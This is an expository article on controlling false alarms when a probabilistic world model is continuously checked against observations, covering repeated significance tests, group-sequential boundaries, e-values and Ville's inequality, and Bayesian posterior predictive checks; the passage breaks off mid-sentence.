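# False alarm control when a model continuously checks its own fit

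## Why repeated checks eventually accuse a correct model

False alarm control limits how often a statistical monitor raises an alarm when nothing is wrong. It matters whenever a probabilistic model is in use and is repeatedly checked against events. A world model, as used here, gives probabilities for the next observation, given the history and, where relevant, the action taken. For example, a delivery robot may have a world model that produces, before each day's round, a distribution for how long the round will take. In the evening, software compares the actual duration with that distribution to detect misspecification, which means that the true process is not among those the model allows. A single very long round is weak evidence of misspecification, because a correct model also gives such rounds some probability. The software therefore needs a rule for how much disagreement is too much,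 and it has to apply that rule every evening, with no set end date.

Two proposals for safer AI systems depend on someone noticing when a world model is wrong. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) want a verifier to prove that an AI system meets a safety specification, or at least to bound the probability that it does. The result holds relative to a world model, so it protects people only as far as that model is right. They write that the designers' assumptions "may hold only part of the time", ask for a model that people can audit or monitor at run time, and advise designers to assume that conditions will shift. They add that if the model errs with probability at most ε per step, a policy proved safe over n steps stays safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is 0.37 for ε = 0.001 and a thousand steps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic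 Risks* (2025) proposes the Scientist AI, which joins a world model that generates causal theories to an inference machine that answers questions from them. In a newer statement of this design, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) define safety relative to the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the prior and the training data. They grant that this posterior can be mistaken under misspecification, and that their theorems don't establish whether it identifies the relevant hazards. Comparing its predictions with events is one way to find out. Their design also limits how people may respond to an alarm. Outcomes seen after deployment may enter the dataset of a later training run, but nobody may use them to choose among versions of the current predictor.

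*Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026), a preprint on robots and similar machines, proposes that a system respond to unsupported assumptions with more sensing, deferral or abstention. If a false alarm makes a robot abstain, the robot stands idle and its operators have reason to discount the next alarm. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) therefore asks researchers to measure availability as well as harm reduction. It also warns that a monitor may share sensors or internal states with the model it checks, in which case both can fail together. Changing the alarm threshold does not prevent such shared failures.

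### Error measures for one monitor

A monitor tests a null hypothesis, here the claim that the model fits, or still fits. It usually does so by computing a p-value, which is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a disagreement at least as large as the one observed. A test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is 0.05 or less, so it rejects a true null hypothesis at most one time in twenty. The test's power is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that hypothesis is false.

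These notions suit a test that is run once, but a continuous monitor needs measures that cover its whole run. The false alarm probability is the probability that it ever raises an alarm while the null hypothesis is true. The average run length (ARL) is the expected time to the first alarm when nothing is wrong. Detection delay, the time from the start of a real misfit to the alarm, largely replaces power, because a monitor may eventually detect a misfit but do so too late.

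The false alarm probability is easy to confuse with the ARL, which is the average time until a false alarm. Suppose a correct model faces an independent check each day, and each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The ARL is 20 days. If the operator divides that 5% by 365, the ARL rises to 7,300 days, or 20 years, and the chance of a false alarm within the first year falls to just under 5%. Over an unlimited run, however, the false alarm probability is 1 at either setting, because an event with a fixed daily chance, however small, eventually happens.

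### Many looks, many checks

A monitor can repeat a check over time, and it can run many checks each time, such as one for each sensor, route or forecast horizon. If it runs twenty independent checks each day at the 5% level, a correct model fails at least one of them on 64% of days. A later section covers simultaneous checks, which need their own error measures, such as the false discovery rate (the expected share of false alarms among all alarms reported). The rest of this section covers a single check repeated over time.

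If a correct model is checked once a day at the 5% level, using only that day's data, the 365 independent checks in a year produce 18.25 false alarms on average. The probability of no false alarms is 0.95³⁶⁵, or about seven in a billion, and the first is more likely than not to occur by the fourteenth day. Farran (2026) gives the same warning about daily calibration checks in *When Your Model Stops Working*, a preprint on monitoring deployed models, and extends it to ADWIN, a widely used drift detector that adapts the length of its data window. ADWIN bounds the false alarm probability within a single window, but the bound does not hold for the whole stream because the implicit tests accumulate as the stream grows.

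Most monitors do not throw yesterday's data away, and for a growing record the arithmetic changes. Let the model forecast each day's outcome with a normal distribution, and let eᵢ be the error on day i: the outcome minus the forecast mean, divided by the forecast standard deviation. If the model is correct, these errors are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. Their sum after n days is Sₙ, and the standardised sum

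Zₙ = Sₙ / √n

also has a standard normal distribution on any given day. A single test at the 5% level rejects when Zₙ lies beyond ±1.96. The repeated version recomputes Zₙ after each new observation and stops at the first rejection.

Peter Armitage, C. K. McPherson and B. C. Rowe calculated the consequences in 1969 for both normal data and binary data, such as coin tosses. The table combines values for a nominal level of 5% from two later works, the textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* and *Interim analyses of data as they accumulate in laboratory experimentation*.

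| Number of looks | Actual error, normal data | Actual error, binary data |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.142 | – |
| 10 | 0.194 | 0.055 |
| 20 | 0.248 | 0.107 |
| 50 | 0.320 | 0.171 |
| 100 | 0.374 | 0.227 |
| 1,000 | 0.530 | – |

The values in the binary column are lower because a test on such coarse data cannot reject early. Even five identical tosses of a fair coin have probability 1/16, which is above 5%. The blog post *Weekend at Bernoulli’s* (Statistics in Seattle, 2014) repeated the binary calculation with 10,000 simulated runs per entry and obtained 0.057, 0.100, 0.173 and 0.227 for the same four rows.

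A hundred independent tests would have raised a false alarm with probability 0.994. For 100 looks at the growing record, the probability is 0.374, because successive looks share most of their data. The correlation between Zₙ and a later Zₘ is √(n/m). It is 0.995 between days 100 and 101, so the second look adds almost no new information. By day 10,000 the correlation with day 100 has fallen to 0.1, and the two looks are nearly independent. New opportunities for a false alarm therefore arise at a roughly constant rate on a logarithmic time scale. For example, about a quarter of the runs with no alarm after 100 looks raise one by the thousandth.

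### Why the error tends to one

A logarithm grows slowly but without limit, and so does the supply of nearly fresh chances. The law of the iterated logarithm turns this into an exact statement. With probability 1,

lim sup Sₙ / √(2n ln ln n) = 1 as n → ∞.

Zₙ keeps returning to values close to √(2 ln ln n), which grows without bound, so it will eventually cross any fixed threshold, whether 1.96, 3 or 10, even when the model is exactly right.

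The envelope rises very slowly, reaching 1.96 at around n = 920 and 3 only at around n = 10³⁹. The law describes a limit and does not predict the first crossing, which can happen much earlier by chance. About half of all runs have crossed 1.96 by the thousandth look. The slow rise is why raising a fixed threshold can look like a cure in practice. It only postpones the alarm, but the delay may be longer than the robot's working life.

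The uncorrected monitor has an infinite ARL. Let T be the day of its first alarm, and suppose T has a finite mean. By a standard identity of Abraham Wald's, the mean of S_T² would then equal the mean of T. But the alarm sounds only when S_T² is at least 1.96² × T, or 3.84T, so the mean of T would be at least 3.84 times itself, which is impossible. Most runs end in a false alarm within a few thousand looks, but a minority go so long without one that the average is infinite. A monitor can therefore have a high ARL and still be certain to eventually raise a false alarm on a correct model.

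### Remedies for a fixed schedule

Medical statisticians met this problem early because they check trial results repeatedly, to stop a trial as soon as a treatment proves effective or harmful. They keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by requiring stronger evidence at each check than a single test would need.

The simplest fix is the Bonferroni correction, which runs each of K planned looks at level 0.05/K. The probability of at least one false alarm cannot exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so it stays at or below 5% however the looks depend on one another. The level is 0.025 for each of two looks and 0.000137 for daily looks over a year, when Zₙ has to reach about 3.8 to raise an alarm. The correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring looks share false alarms, and the sum counts each shared alarm more than once.

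Stuart Pocock's boundary recovers part of the waste by using the known dependence. It keeps one critical value c for all looks and, for two equally spaced looks, solves

Pr(|Z₁| ≥ c) + Pr(|Z₁| < c and |Z₂| ≥ c) = 0.05,

where Z₁ and Z₂ are the standardised sums at the first and second look. The second term counts only the runs that the first look let pass. *Sequential Analysis* gives the solution as c = 2.178, or a level of 0.0294 at each look in place of Bonferroni's 0.025. For three looks c is 2.289. The gain over Bonferroni widens as looks become more frequent: at ten looks Pocock's level is about 1.1%, against 0.5%.

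The O'Brien–Fleming boundary spreads the error unevenly across looks. For three looks, its critical values are 3.471, 2.454 and 2.004. The value at look k is 2.004 × √(3/k), which is equivalent to a constant limit on the raw sum Sₙ. Only a gross discrepancy can cross the boundary early on, and the last look is almost as powerful as a single test at 1.96. This suits a trial, where the main conclusion comes from the final analysis and the early looks are a safeguard against surprises. The boundary is less suitable for a deployed model, because a misfit in the first week can do as much harm as one in the last, and the schedule's end date has no special importance.

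Both boundaries require the number and spacing of the looks in advance. Gordon Lan and David DeMets relaxed this in 1983 with alpha spending, alpha being the customary name for the permitted error. The designer fixes a function that says how much of the 5% may be gone by the time a fraction t of the planned data is in. One function, which imitates Pocock's boundary, is

α(t) = 0.05 × ln(1 + (e − 1)t),

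which rises from 0 at t = 0 to 0.05 at t = 1. At each look the analyst works out the new fraction, subtracts what earlier looks have spent, and sets the critical value so that the probability of a first false alarm at this look equals the difference.

In a worked example from *Sequential Analysis*, a study plans 198 observations and three equally spaced looks, at significance levels of 0.0226, 0.0217 and 0.0217. The first look then takes place at observation 76 instead of 66. Since 76/198 is 0.384, the function now gives levels of 0.0253, 0.0204 and 0.0216. The overall error rate is still 5%, provided the decision to look does not depend on the data. An analyst who schedules an extra look because the last result seemed suspicious can push the error rate above 5% again.

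### Monitoring without an end date

All of these methods require a planned end to the study. Pocock and O'Brien–Fleming compute their thresholds for a fixed set of looks, and the spending function needs the planned total to compute t. Once t reaches 1, the whole false alarm budget has been used, and the monitor cannot raise an alarm over any later disagreement, however large, without breaking the guarantee. An operator can grant the monitor a new 5% every January, but the risk then accumulates over years as it originally did over days. After ten such years, a correct model has about a 40% chance of having triggered at least one false alarm.

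Bonferroni's method can work without a fixed horizon if the levels shrink fast enough. A monitor that tests on day k at level 0.05/(k(k + 1)) has at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false alarm, because these levels add up to 0.05 over an infinite run. But the threshold keeps rising, to about 5.1 standard deviations after one year and 5.9 after ten.

The econometricians Chu, White and Stinchcombe posed the open-ended problem in its modern form in *Monitoring Structural Change* (1996). Existing tests were "one-shot", meaning that they searched for a break within a historical dataset of fixed size. By the law of the iterated logarithm, an analyst who reapplies such a test whenever new data arrive will eventually report a nonexistent break with probability 1. Chu, White and Stinchcombe proposed two procedures for continuous monitoring. Fluctuation monitoring re-estimates the model's parameters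 as data come in and tracks how far they move from the historical estimates, while CUSUM monitoring tracks the cumulative sum of the forecast errors. In both, the boundary rises over time, faster than the iterated logarithm requires, so that the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below the chosen level.

Such a boundary can rise very gently. For the standardised sum Zₙ of the robot's forecast errors, the curve

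√(7.82 + ln n)

has the property that a correct model crosses it, at any time on an unlimited run of daily checks, with probability no greater than 5%. It stands at 2.8 on the first day, 3.7 after a year and 4.0 after ten years. Suppose now that the model is wrong from the start and that its forecasts are too low by 0.2 standard deviations every day. Zₙ then grows on average like 0.2√n, which gives a rough date for the alarm under each rule.

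| Rule | False alarms under a correct model | Day on which the average Zₙ reaches the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Constant 1.96 | certain eventually | 96 |
| Bonferroni over one year | at most 5% in that year, no valid alarms afterwards | about 363 |
| Bonferroni with shrinking levels | at most 5% ever | about 710 |
| Rising curve √(7.82 + ln n) | at most 5% ever | about 340 |

Protection against false alarms more than triples the wait in this example. With a boundary of the right shape, protection over an unlimited run requires no longer a wait than Bonferroni protection over a single year. Such boundaries come from statistics that remain valid at every moment. In *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments*, a preprint on survey research, Molitor, Gosciak and Lindon (2026) use one such statistic, the e-process, to let researchers look at accumulating results as often as they like.

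The procedures of Chu and colleagues have limits that matter for a deployed world model. They control the error only asymptotically, so the stated 5% is an approximation, although simulations in the same article supported it. They also need a past period when the model was sound. Knorre, Wagner and Grupe (2020), who build on the approach in *Monitoring Cointegrating Polynomial Regressions*, describe this calibration period as known, or at least assumed, to be free of structural change. If the fault is already present in that period, the monitor treats it as normal.

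Detection depends on when the break comes, as well as on its size and the amount of noise. A statistic that averages over the whole record dilutes a late change with all the earlier good data. For the robot, a bias of 0.2 that begins after 1,000 sound days raises the average Zₙ to only about 1.2 by day 1,200, whereas the same 200 days of bias at the start would have raised it to 2.8. This is consistent with simulations by Leisch, Hornik and Kuan (2000), in which their tests, some using moving estimates from recent data only, compared favourably with the recursive test of 1996 when the change occurred late.

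## Evidence that may be inspected at any time

The curve √(7.82 + ln n) from the last section keeps its 5% guarantee on every day of an unlimited run. The simplest way to explain how a statistic can do this is through gambling. Suppose a gambler doubts the delivery robot's world model and may bet against its forecasts at the odds they imply. If the model fits, these odds are fair, and she cannot expect a profit however cleverly she bets. If she grows rich anyway, either she was very lucky or the forecasts are wrong. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods that use this gambler's wealth as a measure of evidence.

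### A fair bet against a forecast

Before each round, the gambler pays one unit for a ticket whose payout depends on how long the round takes. The payout is never negative, and if the forecast is right, it averages at most one unit. Such a payout is an e-value, a nonnegative statistic whose expected value is at most 1 under the null hypothesis. A payout of 20 means she has multiplied her stake by 20 at the model's odds.

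The basic example is a likelihood ratio. Let p(x) be the probability density that the model states for the outcome x, and let q(x) be the density from any rival forecast. If the model is right, a ticket that pays q(x)/p(x) has the average payout

∫ p(x) · q(x)/p(x) dx = ∫ q(x) dx = 1.

Conversely, any ticket B(x) with an average payout of exactly 1 defines a rival density, q(x) = B(x)p(x), so choosing a fair bet against a single forecast always means choosing a rival forecast.

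Now let the gambler start with one unit and put her whole wealth into a new ticket every day. If Bₙ is the payout per unit on day n, her wealth after n days is

Wₙ = B₁ × B₂ × … × Bₙ.

The rival forecast may change daily and depend on everything that has happened so far. The only requirement is that, given the past, Bₙ has a mean of at most 1 if the model fits. The outcomes need not be independent, because each bet uses a one-step-ahead prediction that already takes the history into account. Under the null hypothesis, the expected value of tomorrow's wealth, given the past, is therefore at most today's wealth. Such a process is called a supermartingale, or a martingale if the two are always equal.

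Wₙ is also an e-process, a running e-value whose mean is at most 1 whenever someone chooses to stop and look. If the null hypothesis contains many distributions, the gambler plays a separate game against each one, with the same outcomes in every game, and reports her smallest fortune. Ramdas and colleagues give examples of large null hypotheses for which no single game against the whole hypothesis offers a profitable bet, but this minimum can still grow.

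### Ville's inequality

A monitor can turn the gambler's wealth into an alarm by waiting for it to reach 1/α, which is 20 for a 5% false alarm probability. Ville's inequality guarantees that, under the null hypothesis,

Pr(Wₙ ≥ 1/α for some n) ≤ α.

The proof is short. Let the gambler stop betting on the first day T on which her wealth reaches 1/α, and let her keep what she has. Staking nothing is a permitted bet, so her mean wealth on any day n is still at most 1. In the runs where T ≤ n, she holds at least 1/α, and in all other runs she holds at least 0. Therefore

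1 ≥ mean wealth on day n ≥ (1/α) × Pr(T ≤ n),

which gives Pr(T ≤ n) ≤ α. This holds for every n, however large, so it holds for the whole run.

Under a correct model, the gambler's average wealth cannot rise, so large values must be rare across the entire run. The wealth can therefore stay below a fixed threshold forever, unlike the standardised sum Zₙ. It can also fall after a peak, so an operator might report only the highest wealth so far, Mₙ. Mₙ is not an e-process, because nobody could have known at the peak that it was the time to stop. Its inverse, 1/Mₙ, is still useful as an anytime-valid p-value. Under the null hypothesis, the chance that 1/Mₙ ever drops to 0.05 or below is at most 5%.

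### Origins

Jean Ville introduced these martingales in a 1939 book on the foundations of probability and called his inequality the theorem of gamblers' ruin. The inequality bounds the chance that a gambler who starts with one unit ever wins a casino's entire capital in a fair game.

Abraham Wald arrived at the same process from quality control. His sequential probability ratio test of 1945 multiplies likelihood ratios as the data arrive, rejecting the null hypothesis if the product reaches an upper boundary and accepting it if the product falls to a lower one. For a false alarm probability of 5% and a power of 80%, the usual approximations place the boundaries at 16 and 0.21. A factory inspector needs both boundaries because good batches have to be released. A monitor that stopped at the lower boundary would accept the world model and never check it again.

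In the late 1960s Donald Darling and Herbert Robbins developed tests without a lower boundary. They called these "tests of power one" because, if run long enough, they reject a false null hypothesis with probability 1. If the null hypothesis is true, such a test runs forever with probability at least 1 − α. *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), a preprint, states that Wald's test without its lower boundary is the e-value test. It also shows that e-value tests are formally equivalent to methods that medical statisticians already use to change a trial's sample size midway, although e-values require less knowledge of how the test statistic behaves under the null hypothesis.

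### A worked example

Suppose, as before, that the robot's standardised forecast errors are independent and normal with mean 0 and variance 1 if the model fits. In truth their mean is 0.5, because rounds take half a standard deviation longer than forecast. Assume for now that the gambler suspects exactly this shift. Her ticket on an error x pays

B(x) = exp(−(x − 0.5)²/2) / exp(−x²/2) = exp(0.5x − 0.125).

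An error of 1 multiplies her wealth by 1.45, an error of 0 by 0.88 and an error of −1 by 0.54. With Sₙ as the sum of the first n errors, her wealth is

Wₙ = exp(0.5Sₙ − 0.125n).

Each day the logarithm of her wealth changes by 0.5x − 0.125. Since x now averages 0.5, the e-process has an average growth rate of 0.25 − 0.125 = 0.125 on the log scale. The logarithm has to climb from 0 to ln 20, or 3.00, so the alarm comes after about 3.00/0.125 = 24 observations. If the model were right, the logarithm would fall by 0.125 a day on average. Her median wealth after 24 days would then be 0.05, but the mean would still be 1 because a few runs would end with very high wealth.

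Wealth usually jumps past 20 instead of landing on it, and the figure of 24 days does not account for this. A standard correction for the overshoot gives an average wait of 26 to 27 days and an actual false alarm probability of about 3.7% instead of 5%. The wait varies widely. Half of all runs raise the alarm by about day 21, but a fifth have still not done so by day 38.

A fixed-sample test for the same upward shift, at the 5% level and with 80% power, needs

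(1.645 + 0.842)² / 0.5² ≈ 25

observations, where 1.645 is the critical value and 0.842 is the normal quantile for 80%. The two figures look alike but measure different things. The fixed-sample test looks once, on day 25. It misses the shift in 20% of cases, and its 5% guarantee does not allow a second look. The betting monitor looks every day and eventually detects the shift in every run, but by day 25 it has done so in only about 61% of them. It reaches 80% around day 38. If the operator ends the monitoring on that day, the average run uses about 22 observations, slightly fewer than the fixed-sample test, because so many runs finish early.

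They also differ in what they assume. The fixed-sample test needs a date chosen in advance and a guess at the shift in order to choose it, but its decision rule, Z₂₅ > 1.645, is the same whatever the guess. The bet needs no date, but its size depends on the guess every day. If the gambler bets on a shift of δ and the true shift is μ, the growth rate is

δμ − δ²/2.

The growth rate of a bet on a shift of δ is highest when δ equals the true shift μ, where it is μ²/2. A bet on 0.5 has a growth rate of zero when the true shift is 0.25. Against the bias of 0.2 from the last section, the same bet loses 0.025 a day on the logarithmic scale, and roughly half of all runs never raise an alarm even though the model is wrong.

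### Two rules for the gambler

The first rule is that the gambler must fix her bet before she knows the outcome. Suppose that she instead waits for each error and then claims to have bet on a shift of 0.5 in whichever direction the error went. Her payout becomes exp(0.5|x| − 0.125), which has a mean of 1.38 even when the model is correct. The logarithm of her wealth then grows by about 0.27 a day, and she wrongly rejects a correct model after about eleven days. Ramdas and colleagues call a less obvious version of this abuse e-hacking, in which an analyst runs many betting strategies on the same data and reports only the most successful.

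An honest gambler can still pursue several strategies by dividing her money among them at the start. The average of several e-values is an e-value even if they depend on one another, so averaging can also merge evidence from different checks. With K strategies and equal shares, she always has at least 1/K of what she would have had by betting everything on the best one, so the logarithm of her wealth is at most ln K lower. In the worked example, she splits the money between an upward and a downward shift of 0.5, and the gap of ln 2 takes ln 2/0.125, or between five and six days, to make up.

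The second rule is never to stake everything on an outcome that might not occur. Suppose the model gives each round a 50% chance of running late, while the true chance is 60%. A gambler who starts with 1 and stakes all her money on "late" at even odds doubles it with probability 0.6 and loses it with probability 0.4, so each bet multiplies her mean wealth by 1.2. After ten rounds her mean wealth is 6.2, but this comes entirely from the 0.6% of runs in which every round was late and she holds 1,024. In every other run she is bankrupt, and no later evidence against the model, however strong, can raise her wealth above zero.

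If she stakes only a fraction f of her wealth, the growth rate is

0.6 ln(1 + f) + 0.4 ln(1 − f).

At f = 0.5 the growth rate is −0.034, so her wealth tends to zero despite an expected gain of 10% a day. The best fraction is 0.2, with a growth rate of 0.020. Betting this fraction multiplies her wealth by 1.2 after a late round and by 0.8 after a punctual one, which are the likelihood ratios 0.6/0.5 and 0.4/0.5. In general, when the alternative is known, the likelihood ratio has the highest growth rate of any bet. John Kelly proposed maximising the expected logarithm of wealth in 1956, and Leo Breiman showed in 1961 that, for independent and identically distributed outcomes, this also minimises the expected time to reach a very high threshold.

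### When the size of the misfit is unknown

The designer of a monitor rarely knows how the model will be wrong. One answer, which Wald mentioned in passing, is plug-in betting: each day the gambler estimates the shift from past errors and bets on that estimate. The e-process is valid however poor the estimates are, because each one uses only earlier data. Poor estimates do slow its growth. If the gambler bets on the mean of the n − 1 previous errors, the estimate has a variance of 1/(n − 1), and the expected growth on day n is

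μ²/2 − 1/(2(n − 1)).

The losses add up to roughly half the logarithm of n. They are largest at the start, when she has little data to learn from. When the data fall into categories, plug-in betting can also bankrupt her. After a week without a late round, the observed frequency of lateness is zero, and a gambler who uses that frequency as her probability loses everything on the first late round. Ramdas and colleagues recommend smoothing the estimate slightly so that no possible outcome has probability zero.

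The other answer is a mixture. At the start the gambler spreads her money over all possible shifts and lets each portion grow or shrink by itself. If she spreads it according to a standard normal distribution, the total has a closed form:

Wₙ = exp(Sₙ² / (2(n + 1))) / √(n + 1).

The portions bet on the wrong shifts shrink, and the portion bet near the true shift makes up more and more of the total. The divisor √(n + 1) is the loss from not knowing where to bet, and its logarithm again grows like half the logarithm of n.

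The table gives the day on which the expected logarithm of wealth reaches ln 20 for each of these bets when the true shift is 0.5.

| Bet | What the designer has to know | Day |
|---|---|---|
| Upward shift of 0.5 | size and direction | 24 |
| Half the money on +0.5, half on −0.5 | size | about 30 |
| Standard normal mixture | rough scale | about 36 |
| Plug-in, mean of past errors | neither | about 42 |

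The curve √(7.82 + ln n) also comes from a mixture that spreads the money evenly over all shifts from minus to plus infinity. Its starting capital is infinite, so Ville's inequality does not apply directly, but Ramdas and colleagues cite an extension that covers such cases. For a bias of 0.2, this curve needed about 340 days. A bet on exactly 0.2 has a growth rate of 0.02 and would need about 150 days, so more than half of the wait comes from not knowing the shift.

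### Confidence sequences

An alarm signals that the mean error is not zero, but the operator will also want to know how large it is. An analyst can run one e-process for each candidate value of the mean, testing the claim that this value is the true one, and discard every value whose e-process reaches 20. The values that remain each day form a range, and the series of daily ranges is called a confidence sequence. With probability at least 95%, the true mean lies in all of the ranges, because the analyst discards it only if its own e-process reaches 20, which happens with probability at most 5%.

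With the standard normal mixture, the range after 100 days is the average error plus or minus 0.33. An ordinary 95% confidence interval, which is valid only for a single day chosen in advance, would be plus or minus 0.20. After 1,000 days, the range is plus or minus 0.114 and the ordinary interval is plus or minus 0.062. This agrees with Ramdas and colleagues' report that confidence sequences tend to be 1.5 to 2 times as wide as ordinary intervals. If the true mean changes over time, the same formula gives a range for its running average up to each day, so a recent change may be hard to see.

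### The price in statistical power

The main objection to these methods is that they have less power than a test with a planned sample size. Koning and van Meer (2025), in *Anytime Validity is Free*, consider 100 observations from a normal distribution whose mean is 0 under the null hypothesis but is actually 0.3. The ordinary one-sided test detects the shift with probability 91%. Within those observations, a likelihood-ratio process built for a shift of exactly 0.3 reaches 20 in 79% of runs, and a plug-in version does so in only 47%. *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026), a preprint, simulates a trial with two treatment arms, a yes-or-no outcome and 20 planned looks. A group-sequential boundary, from the same family as Pocock's, had 86.1% power, compared with 72.3% for the e-value.

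A procedure that controls false alarms at every stopping time inevitably loses some power. The review *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) points out that such a procedure cannot beat the best test for a fixed sample size at that size. How much power it loses depends on the betting strategy, how well the strategy matches the true effect, and how long monitoring continues.

Defenders of e-values question comparisons based on power at a fixed date, because that measure doesn't account for how early an alarm comes. Ramdas and colleagues report that, with early stopping, the expected number of observations is about the same as in a fixed-sample test of equal power, or lower. The worked example, with its averages of 22 and 25 days, is consistent with this claim, but it favors the e-process by assuming a bet on the right shift.

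One can also design the bet around a planned end, as *Adaptive clinical trials based on design-optimal e-values with automatic curtailment* (2026), another preprint, does for small trials with yes-or-no outcomes. Its tuned designs match or exceed the power of a single binomial test at the end of the trial and need fewer patients on average when the treatment works.

Koning and van Meer go further and argue that anytime validity costs nothing if there is a maximum sample size N. They start from the ordinary test at N and, after each observation, compute the probability Qₙ that this test will end in a rejection, given the data so far and assuming that the null hypothesis holds for the rest. For the one-sided test of a normal mean at level α,

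Qₙ = 1 − Φ((z√N − Sₙ) / √(N − n)),

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z the critical value. Qₙ starts at α and ends at 1 or 0, in exact agreement with the ordinary test. Under the null hypothesis it is a martingale, since today's probability of a future event is always the average of tomorrow's.

In the preprint *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, Holmes and Walker (2026) build a stopping rule on this idea, which goes back to a 1982 proposal by Gordon Lan and others. They reject as soon as Qₙ reaches a threshold γ, such as 0.95. By the martingale inequality, the false alarm probability is at most the starting value of Qₙ divided by γ, so they tighten the level of the final test from 0.05 to 0.0475. This lowers the power from 90% to about 89.5%. Raising the maximum sample size from 500 to 509 restores it, and when the shift is real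 the average run stops after 400 observations. They also show that the inequality is slightly conservative, since simulation under the null hypothesis gives a threshold of 0.88 for the same error rate. Simulation also works for tests in which Qₙ is not a martingale, such as the t-test with unknown variance.

In their most striking comparison, with a true shift of 0.13 and about 500 observations, they report a power of 0.90 for the fixed-sample test, 0.91 for their own procedure and 0.44 for an e-process. Much of the gap arises because the e-process is poorly matched to this shift. The e-process they write down is the standard normal mixture, which puts weight on shifts in both directions and mostly on shifts far larger than 0.13. A likelihood-ratio process for a shift of exactly 0.13 would have a power of about 0.79. The figure of 0.90 is also for a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would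 have a power of about 0.83.

For a deployed world model, the larger difficulty is that Qₙ requires an end date. Divided by its starting value, Qₙ is an e-process: the wealth of a gambler who has bet everything on the test rejecting at N. In the worked example, N = 25 and α = 0.05, and the final test rejects if the sum of the errors exceeds 8.2. If the sum is 8 after 20 days, this gambler has 9.2 units, while the gambler with the likelihood-ratio bet has 4.5. If the next five errors sum to zero, the total is still 8 on day 25, so the first gambler has nothing left, while the second has 2.4 units and can keep betting.

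Before the end date, the operator can use Koning and van Meer's method, which takes the current value of an unfinished test as the significance level of a new one. On day 20, Qₙ is 0.46, so the operator could abandon the old end date and start a new test on later data at a level of 46%. The false alarm probability of the whole procedure would still be at most 5%.

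## Turning a Bayesian model's predictions into sequential tests

Unlike the forecast the gambler bet against in the last section, a Bayesian world model has unknown parameters, such as how far the robot's rounds typically overrun. It starts from a prior distribution over their values and updates it to a posterior as data arrive, so its forecasts change with every observation. The claim that the model fits also covers many possible processes, one for each parameter value. These differences affect which bets are fair and what a 5% guarantee means.

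### Posterior predictive checks

Bayesian statisticians often examine a fitted model with a posterior predictive check. They draw parameter values from the posterior, simulate a new dataset from each draw, and compare the simulations with the real data on some statistic, such as the average error. The posterior predictive p-value is the share of simulated datasets in which the statistic is at least as large as in the real one.

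The same data serve both to fit the posterior and to test it. Bayarri and Berger objected to this "double use" in 2000, in a passage that *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* (2014) quotes. To see the effect, suppose that the robot's standardised errors are independent and normal with variance 1 and an unknown mean θ, the bias, and that the model gives θ a standard normal prior. After 25 days with an average error of x̄, the posterior mean of θ is (25/26)x̄, so the simulated averages centre almost exactly on the real one. The p-value for the average is

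1 − Φ(0.137x̄).

If the model is right, 95% of these p-values lie between 0.39 and 0.61, whereas proper p-values would be uniform between 0 and 1. Under the model, the chance of an average error of 5 or more is about one in two million before any data are seen. Yet an average error of 5 produces a p-value of 0.25, and the p-value does not fall below 0.05 until the average reaches 12.

Some statistics avoid this problem. For example, the spread of the errors around their own average has the same distribution whatever θ is, so fitting θ does not pull the simulated spreads towards the real one. *Bayesian Checking of the Second Levels of Hierarchical Models* (2008) warns of extreme conservatism unless the statistic is nearly ancillary, meaning that its distribution hardly depends on the parameters. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (2026) notes that the p-values generally cluster around 1/2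 even under the true model.

Xiao-Li Meng described this clustering mathematically in 1994. In the account of *Identifiability and Falsifiability* (2023), he showed that if the data come from the model, a posterior predictive p-value P is smaller in convex order than a uniform variable U: the mean of φ(P) is at most the mean of φ(U) for every convex function φ. Taking φ(p) = max(0, 2α − p) gives

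α × Pr(P ≤ α) ≤ mean of φ(P) ≤ mean of φ(U) = 2α²,

and therefore Pr(P ≤ α) ≤ 2α. At the 5% level, the check can thus reject a correct model up to 10% of the time, although it usually rejects far less often.

Applying a Bonferroni correction to these p-values, with every level halved to allow for the factor of two, would preserve the false alarm guarantee but make the monitor nearly useless, because the p-values are already too rarely small and the correction only makes the alarm rule stricter. Pooling many of them does not reliably help either. *Posterior predictive p-values and the convex order* shows that the product of many independent ones tends to be larger than the product of uniform variables, so Fisher's method, which combines p-values by multiplying them, can also be conservative.

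In *Post-Processing Posterior Predictive P-values*, Hjort (2005) proposes correcting the p-value with a second round of simulation. The analyst simulates many datasets from the model, refits the posterior to each, computes each one's p-value, and reports where the real p-value ranks among them. For the robot with an average error of 5, this changes the p-value from 0.25 to about one in two million. In *Detecting Model Misspecification in Bayesian Inverse Problems via Variational Gradient Descent*, Liu, Fisher and colleagues (2026) call this refitting impractical for seismic tomography, where each fit requires solving a differential equation many times. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* (2022) cites experiments by Moran, Blei and Ranganath in which such calibration did not resolve the double use of data.

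### One-step-ahead predictions

A more direct remedy is to test the model on data it has not yet been fitted to. *Calibrated Model Criticism Using Split Predictive Checks* fits the model to one part of a dataset and checks it on the rest. Liu and colleagues point out that this is harder when the observations depend on one another, because the held-out part then shares information with the part used for fitting.

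A deployed model's data can be split by time, with each forecast based on earlier outcomes and tested on the next one. In 1984 the statistician Philip Dawid proposed judging a forecasting system only by its one-step-ahead predictions and the outcomes that followed, an approach he called prequential, from "predictive" and "sequential". Each evening the robot's software scores the day's outcome against that morning's forecast before updating the posterior. With the standard normal prior, the forecast for day n is normal with mean Sₙ₋₁/n and variance 1 + 1/n, where Sₙ₋₁ is the sum of the earlier errors. The 1/n in the variance reflects the model's remaining uncertainty about θ. Dependence between days doesn't prevent this, as the last section explained.

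The gambler can now bet exactly as before. If qₙ is the rival's density for day n and pₙ is the Bayesian model's own, her wealth is

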